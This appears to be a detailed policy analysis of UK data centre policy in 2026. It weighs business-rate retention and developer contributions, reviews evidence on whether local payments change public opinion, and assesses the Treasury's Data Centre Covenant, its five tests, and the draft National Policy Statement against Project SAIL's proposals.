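So the cost might be between £30 million and £90 million a year. It could be higher if the government's £5 million to £10 million counts only the extra money a council would keep, or if the levy would have been large. After a reset, other councils would also miss out on the half that now stays local. The cost could be lower because the 6 gigawatts covers the whole UK and includes growth zones, and ministers have already promised full retention for those in England.

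The NHS in England spends roughly £200 billion a year, so £90 million would fund it for about four hours. Campbell's objection is therefore stronger as a point about fairness than as a warning about the NHS. The fairness question is whether taxpayers should fund the local benefits of a project whose owner can afford to pay for them.

A 500-megawatt data centre in a North East growth zone could save about £46 million a year under the planned electricity discount, if it ran at about three quarters of full power. The council would keep £5 million to £10 million in business rates from a site like that. Ministers say the discount only passes on what the grid saves, so it is not a subsidy in the ordinary sense. But a company saving that much could clearly afford a local contribution.

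### What a developer contribution could add

The developer would pay for the second half of the taskforce's offer, which addresses part of Campbell's complaint. The reported proposal gives no figure for the contribution. Onshore wind developers usually pay communities £5,000 a year per megawatt of capacity, which offers a starting point. At that rate, a 500-megawatt data centre would contribute £2.5 million a year. A wind farm's capacity is not directly comparable to a data centre's power use, and a data centre can earn far more per megawatt, so councils could reasonably ask for more.

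A contribution is also easier to direct to the people most affected. The extra £2.54 million from full retention would be about £8.50 a year per person in a council area of 300,000. The council might sensibly spend it all on social care, and people living beside the site would hardly notice any benefit. In a village of 2,000, the same sum would be £1,270 per person. If the site is near a boundary, the people who hear the cooling fans may live under a different council, which would get none of the business rates. A community fund could cover people on both sides of the boundary.

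Tax is more reliable than a promise of facilities, because a company has to pay business rates even if it stops caring about local goodwill, while a promise may not survive a change of owner. According to EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026), the taskforce said American opponents distrusted promises from companies and governments, and worried that projects could end up stranded.

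But neither payment protects a town if its data centre closes. If the company left or won a lower valuation, a council with full retention would lose twice as much income as under the ordinary rules. Councils would be unwise to pay for permanent services with money from a single site, and some might do better to put part of it into a reserve.

Six days after the Guardian's report, the government adopted something close to the taskforce's contribution. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) requires developers who want extra state support for "strategic" data centres to agree a Local Benefit Plan linked to the size of the site, on top of existing planning payments.

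### Whether payments change local opinion

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK objected that people would find it "undignified to be bought off by huge tech companies". Better terms are unlikely to satisfy Miller, but his prediction about other people is worth taking seriously because economists have found something similar.

In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people in a part of Switzerland that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste store. When first asked whether they would accept the store in their community, 50.8 per cent said yes. When the question included an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, support fell to 24.6 per cent. Raising the offer made almost no difference. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many people had been willing to accept the store out of civic duty, and that payment weakened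 this motive.

The result may not carry over to data centres. Switzerland had to put its nuclear waste somewhere, and few people in Devon are likely to feel a comparable duty to host a Microsoft data centre. If people feel little duty to begin with, payment can't weaken it much. The Swiss offer was also to pay individuals, which looks more like a bribe than giving tax revenue to an elected council does. Miller's objection therefore applies more to the developer's contribution than to business rates.

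British evidence on wind farms is more encouraging, though it concerns ownership as well as money. In *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?* (2010), Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared residents of Gigha, a Scottish island that owns its turbines, with people in nearby Kintyre, where commercial developers own them. The islanders were more positive, though people in Kintyre were not generally hostile. Gigha had only three small turbines, and its residents had recently bought the whole island together, so they may have felt differently about local projects anyway. The study suggests that control over a project and its income can improve attitudes, but it doesn't show that a payment from the owner would have the same effect.

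The American system is closer to what the taskforce proposed, because local governments there usually keep the property tax on data centres, although many offer discounts to attract them. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, data centres provide more than a third of the county's main budget. The county welcomed them for years, which suggests that the revenue helped. Yet in 2025 its elected supervisors ended the rule that had let developers build in some areas without a public hearing. Opposition has also spread across many other places where the tax stays local. It might have spread sooner without the revenue, but the revenue has not been enough to prevent it.

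These studies and cases differ too much to produce a single estimate of how much a payment changes support. But they suggest that people care who offers the money, who controls it and whether the project seems reasonable. A national framework could help with the first of these, because a standard payment looks less like an attempt to buy off opponents in one village. Residents could control the money through an elected local board. But if they object because the site would take scarce water or power, the developer has to change the project.

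The government could test much of this fairly cheaply. Before a developer applies, researchers could describe the real site to several randomly chosen groups of residents and ask for their views, offering some groups no payment, others a fund they control, and others more money for the council. They could ask again after construction starts, when residents know what the noise and traffic are like.

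The timing of payments would probably affect the results. Business rates become payable only when a data centre is ready to use, which may be years after construction starts, while a developer's contribution can begin as soon as construction does.

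## The government's Data Centre Covenant and draft planning policy

On 28 October 2026, six days after the Guardian reported Project SAIL's proposals, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a Data Centre Covenant in his autumn Budget. Under the covenant, the government offers large data centres faster grid connections and help with planning, and in return expects developers to meet five tests, including investment in the local community. The same afternoon, ministers published a draft National Policy Statement for data centres, which they had been promising since 2025.

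| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 and 23 October 2026 | The press reports Project SAIL's blueprint |
| 28 October, 11.05am | A press report says ministers are considering a covenant |
| 28 October, 1.30pm | The Treasury publishes the covenant |
| 28 October, 3.30pm | Consultation opens on the draft National Policy Statement |
| 3 November | Officials add the consultation questions |
| 4 December | A Commons committee calls for evidence on the draft, and ministers publish a direction on a data centre campus in Norfolk |
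| 7 December | The committee is due to hold its first hearing |
| 21 December | Deadline for written evidence to the committee |
| 8 January 2027 | Consultation on the draft closes |

HM Treasury's published text encourages data centres in general to meet the covenant's tests, and makes meeting them a condition only for "strategic" sites that want extra help from the state. The House of Commons Library calls the covenant voluntary. Early coverage made it sound compulsory. Collins (2026) previewed it that morning in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, and Telecompaper's *UK govt announces new Data Centre Covenant* (2026) described tests that data centres "will have to meet".

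### Which data centres count as strategic

Ministers have not yet defined "strategic". According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), they promised a definition "in due course", along with further criteria that strategic projects would have to meet. Until then, developers and councils can't tell whether to plan for the local investment.

A definition based on size would fit the government's reasons poorly, although it would be the easiest to apply. HM Treasury argued that the NHS, defence and other critical services should not depend entirely on computers abroad. A very large data centre that mostly serves foreign customers would do less for those services than a smaller one with computing capacity set aside for hospitals.

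The Treasury puts the capacity needed by 2030 at 6 gigawatts for AI data centres alone, three times that of all data centres now running. One of its reasons for building them in Britain was to secure access to AI models, but domestic data centres would not have preserved that access in June. Its other reason, that computing power might become scarce worldwide, is better.

### The five tests

| Test | What the government expects | How it describes the standard |
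|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Developers pay any energy costs they create and support clean power | "Credible" commitments for the grid capacity they request |
| Local communities | Strategic sites agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community | "Substantial" investment linked to the size of the site |
| Environment | New sites limit their use of public water and reuse heat where a local user exists | A Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better, and annual reports from strategic sites |
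| Jobs and industry | Developers create local jobs, fund apprenticeships and put UK suppliers first | A "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware from the most important sites |
| Security | Operators give public services reliable access to computing and work with the National Cyber Security Centre | Sharing information and joining government emergency exercises |

The environmental test has the clearest number, a Power Usage Effectiveness limit of 1.3. This measure is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. At 1.3, a site drawing 500 megawatts would use about 385 for computing and 115 for cooling and other overheads. The limit is not very demanding for the companies most likely to build a strategic site. Google has reported an average of about 1.1 for its own data centres for years, and Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law set a limit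 of 1.2 for new ones opening from July 2026. The looser limit does leave room for waterless cooling. But it doesn't cap a site's total power use, and the test applies to a building's designed performance, so somebody would still have to check the result once it is running.

The annual reports may be more useful. In them, strategic sites should publish their energy and water use, emissions, heat reuse and the help they give the grid by changing their demand. Campaigners have asked for much of this information, but the reports begin only after a site is built.

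The other tests depend heavily on adjectives such as "substantial", which a developer could use for an offer of £500,000 a year or £10 million. Ministers said the money could pay for things such as transport, parks and town centres, and that residents should have a meaningful say in how it is spent. It must come on top of planning agreements and the Community Infrastructure Levy, a charge that many English councils make on new buildings. Without that rule, developers could have relabelled money they already owed.

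Ofgem, the energy regulator, could supply some of the missing detail on electricity. Ministers support its proposed commitment fee for data centres, which would presumably discourage speculative requests for grid capacity by making developers commit money to them.

The preference for British suppliers goes further than any of Project SAIL's reported proposals. It could bring private customers to chip designers such as Fractile, in addition to the public contracts in the government's hardware plan. Nvidia, a member of Project SAIL, might lose some sales as a result. Ministers will have to enforce the preference carefully, because British law bans subsidies that depend on buying domestic goods. It is less clear whether priority for a grid connection counts as a subsidy.

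### What developers get and who decides

The main reward is a faster connection to the electricity grid, which the House of Commons Library describes as a key bottleneck for developers. A new Ministerial Control Centre will coordinate the support. The AI minister chairs it, and the Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury and energy ministers assist. Bot Mutiny listed four measures for sites that show enough strategic value:

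- The government will reserve grid connections and reallocate them, including capacity that becomes free when other projects leave the queue.
- It will work with the National Energy System Operator and the network companies to find places with spare capacity before 2030.
- It will help strategic data centres take over connection contracts that other data centres hold for dates before 2030.
- It will let a few "exceptionally strategic" projects generate power on site until their grid connection is ready.

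Reserving capacity doesn't create more of it, so moving a data centre up the queue may make another project wait longer. In places like west London, that project could be new housing. Transferring a contract from one data centre to another avoids most of this problem, but it could reward speculators if a developer with a connection date and no customer can sell its place to one with a customer and ministers' approval.

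On-site power is the hardest measure to reconcile with the environmental test. The Library gives gas turbines as an example. A 500-megawatt site running on gas at full power for a year would emit roughly 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about half a per cent of Britain's greenhouse gas emissions. The government says it will control this option tightly and allow it only where the other measures can't provide power in time. Total emissions will depend on how long "temporary" use lasts, and a company that has paid for turbines will have little reason to hurry the grid connection.

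None of the four measures makes electricity cheaper. The Library cites a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. Some growth zones will have discounts, but elsewhere a developer could meet every test, get its connection early and still decide Britain is too expensive.

### The complaint that the covenant has no teeth

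Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". She said it would throw Britain's climate commitments "under the bus" while other countries were cracking down on the largest data centres. Bot Mutiny found no penalty in the text for a developer that fails a test.

Jones is right about ordinary data centres that want no special help. Their developers can ignore all five tests and apply for planning permission as before. Strategic sites are different because ministers control early grid connections, which developers badly want. If ministers refuse them to companies with weak plans, the tests could change developers' behaviour without any fines.

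That threat mostly disappears once the site has its connection. Suppose a data centre starts drawing power in 2029 and has promised to pay for local projects until 2049. If it stops paying in 2032, ministers would find it very hard to cut off a site that by then runs services for the NHS. Ministers could put the promises into a binding contract before they help, with a deposit that the developer loses if it defaults. Large data centres tend to open in stages, so ministers could also release the reserved power in stages, as the developer keeps its promises.

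Ministers may also be reluctant to refuse support. They want 6 gigawatts within about four years, and developers know that each refusal would make that target harder to reach. A published minimum for each test would make refusing easier, because ministers could point to a rule that applies to everyone.

The government presents the covenant as a fair exchange. According to *Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026), ministers offered "faster and more certain delivery" in return for responsible development with lasting local benefits. HM Treasury also argued that more data centres could lower other customers' bills by spreading the energy system's fixed costs across more users.

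Sean Langford of SmartestEnergy, an energy supplier, argued in *The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece* (2026) that the Covenant leaves out some of the people who have to make it work, and would deliver value only if suppliers, developers and operators planned for growth together. His company has an obvious interest in being included, but he has a point, since a data centre that can shift some of its demand away from busy hours needs a supply contract that rewards it for doing so.

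### What the draft policy would change

The draft National Policy Statement concerns planning permission for the largest sites in England. According to Burges Salmon, since January 2026 data centre developers have been able to ask ministers for a "section 35 direction", which moves a project from the local council to the national planning process. The Planning Inspectorate then examines the application, and a secretary of state decides it.

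Until now developers have had little guidance on which data centres qualify for the national planning route. The law firm CMS warned of "significant uncertainty" while no policy specific to data centres existed. The draft would set the threshold at a rated IT load of 100 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026). That counts only the power for the computers. At the covenant's efficiency standard, such a site would draw about 130 megawatts in total, roughly a quarter of the minimum for a growth zone but several times the average for a data centre in Slough. Developers would still have to request the national route, so meeting the threshold would probably allow them to use it without requiring them to.

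Under the Planning Act 2008, the secretary of state generally has to follow a National Policy Statement in force, unless the harm from a project would outweigh its benefits or approval would break the law. The act also allows inspectors to disregard objections to the policy itself. Once ministers adopt a statement that Britain needs large data centres, a resident can still argue that a particular one would be too noisy or would take scarce water, but would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that the country doesn't need it.

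The consultation is therefore the main chance for the public to dispute the national case. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) invites responses from anyone, especially developers, planning authorities and communities near existing or proposed sites. The consultation opened on 28 October without its list of questions, which officials added six days later, leaving 66 days, including Christmas, to answer them. The statement would apply in England, though it may also count in planning decisions in Scotland and Wales.

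The House of Commons has set up a committee to examine the draft policy statement, chaired by Toby Perkins and with members from seven existing select committees. According to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026), the committee will ask whether 100 megawatts is the right threshold, whether the draft protects the green belt and other landscapes, and how the draft deals with several data centres in one area. The last question matters in places like Slough, where each site might be acceptable alone but the sites together might exhaust the local grid.

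The committee will also ask whether the draft gives enough weight to local benefits. After the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on a Gloucestershire wind turbine, a minister would take a legal risk by approving a data centre because its developer had promised to improve a park. Ministers can safely reward a good Local Benefit Plan with a grid connection or a quicker timetable, but they have to base the planning decision on planning reasons.

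At the hearing on 7 December, MPs expect to discuss the draft's "presumption of development consent" and public confidence in the planning system, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). Under such a presumption, ministers start from approval and need reasons to refuse. The witnesses come from techUK, the Social Market Foundation, a government data centre framework, National Grid, Ofgem and the system operator. They are well placed to discuss demand and electricity, but none of them represents residents. The committee plans further sessions.

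Developers are acting before the policy is final. On 4 December, with five weeks left in the consultation on the policy for such projects, ministers published a section 35 direction in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026), following an application by EPL Norfolk Ltd. A direction doesn't grant permission, and preparing a full application usually takes many months, so the final statement may well be in force before ministers decide the case.

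Councils still decide applications for smaller sites, but the House of Commons Library says national policy now requires English councils to give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres when they write local plans and decide applications. A council will need stronger local reasons than before to refuse a 50-megawatt site.

### Comparison with Project SAIL's proposals

The table compares the government's documents with the Project SAIL proposals that the press described in detail, rather than with all ten recommendations.

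| Project SAIL's proposal | What the government has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Prosperity Compact between government, business, regions and citizens | Made an offer to developers, with residents involved through Local Benefit Plans | Partly adopted |
| A national framework of recommended benefits for councils and mayors to use | Required a plan from strategic sites that want support, without recommended terms | Partly adopted |
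| A developer contribution that rises with the size of the site | Linked the Local Benefit Plan to size, without giving an amount | Adopted for strategic sites |
| Councils keep all business rates from data centres | Promised this for English growth zones in 2025; the covenant's tests and grid measures do not extend it | Already policy in part |
| Training for the national workforce | Asked data centre developers to fund apprenticeships and training | Partly adopted |
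| Faster AI adoption across the economy | Left this to other policies, including the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Absent from both documents |

The government has done more on the Project SAIL proposals that developers would pay for than on those the Treasury would fund, which is unsurprising in a Budget. Requiring developers to pay partly answers Donald Campbell's complaint that the companies would not pay a penny more, at least for strategic sites, although nobody yet knows how much they will pay.

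The covenant differs most from the compact in who takes part. Ministers set the terms, developers choose whether to accept them, and residents help decide how to spend the money. The covenant gives residents no additional way to object to the data centre itself. In 2025 Parliament voted to remove developers' legal duty to consult residents before applying by the national route, so for some projects the Local Benefit Plan may be residents' first formal discussion with the company.

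The last row of the table matters most for the £75 billion, because the covenant and the draft statement cover building data centres rather than using AI. A quicker planning process for a data centre in Norfolk does not help a manufacturer in Leicester use AI well.

### Whether the blueprint influenced ministers

Ministers had been working on the planning policy long before the blueprint appeared. In a 2025 statement recorded by UK Parliament, the government said DSIT would prepare a National Policy Statement for data centres. Burges Salmon reported that ministers also planned to consult on calling data centres "Critical National Priority" infrastructure, which would count in an application's favour. DSIT had intended to publish the draft by February 2026, according to CMS, but missed that date. An MP asked in May when it would appear, and Narayan replied in June. The email address for responses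 still belongs to DSIT, which has been abolished, though the address may simply not have been updated.

The covenant's history is harder to trace. Most of it was almost certainly in draft already, because six days is very little time for the Treasury to agree five tests and a set of grid measures with several other departments. However, the taskforce had sent its submission to ministers before the Guardian saw it, so ministers could have read it somewhat earlier than 22 October.

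The similarity between the two on local payments is weak evidence of influence. Both link the developer's contribution to the size of the site, but onshore wind developers already pay communities by the megawatt, and officials could easily have copied that arrangement. The preference for British suppliers and the environmental standard don't resemble anything in the reported proposals.

The government's public reply also reveals little about what ministers were planning. The spokesperson who answered the Guardian only defended existing policy, yet within a week ministers had asked strategic sites to do more than the planning system requires. Ministers may not have changed their minds in that time, since spokespeople rarely disclose Budget measures in advance.

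Project SAIL's members may have had more influence separately than the taskforce had through its report. In a February letter to Kendall about the planning policy, Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), civil society groups said they knew the technology industry had "already engaged with the Government". Companies as large as Microsoft can get meetings with ministers without a taskforce. Departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, and those for summer and autumn 2026 would be the best place to check who met whom before the Budget.

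The taskforce has a better chance of influencing decisions that are still open. Ministers have yet to define a strategic data centre, decide how much a Local Benefit Plan should be worth and finish the planning statement. Project SAIL, its members and the people campaigning against their data centres can all respond to the consultation until 8 January.
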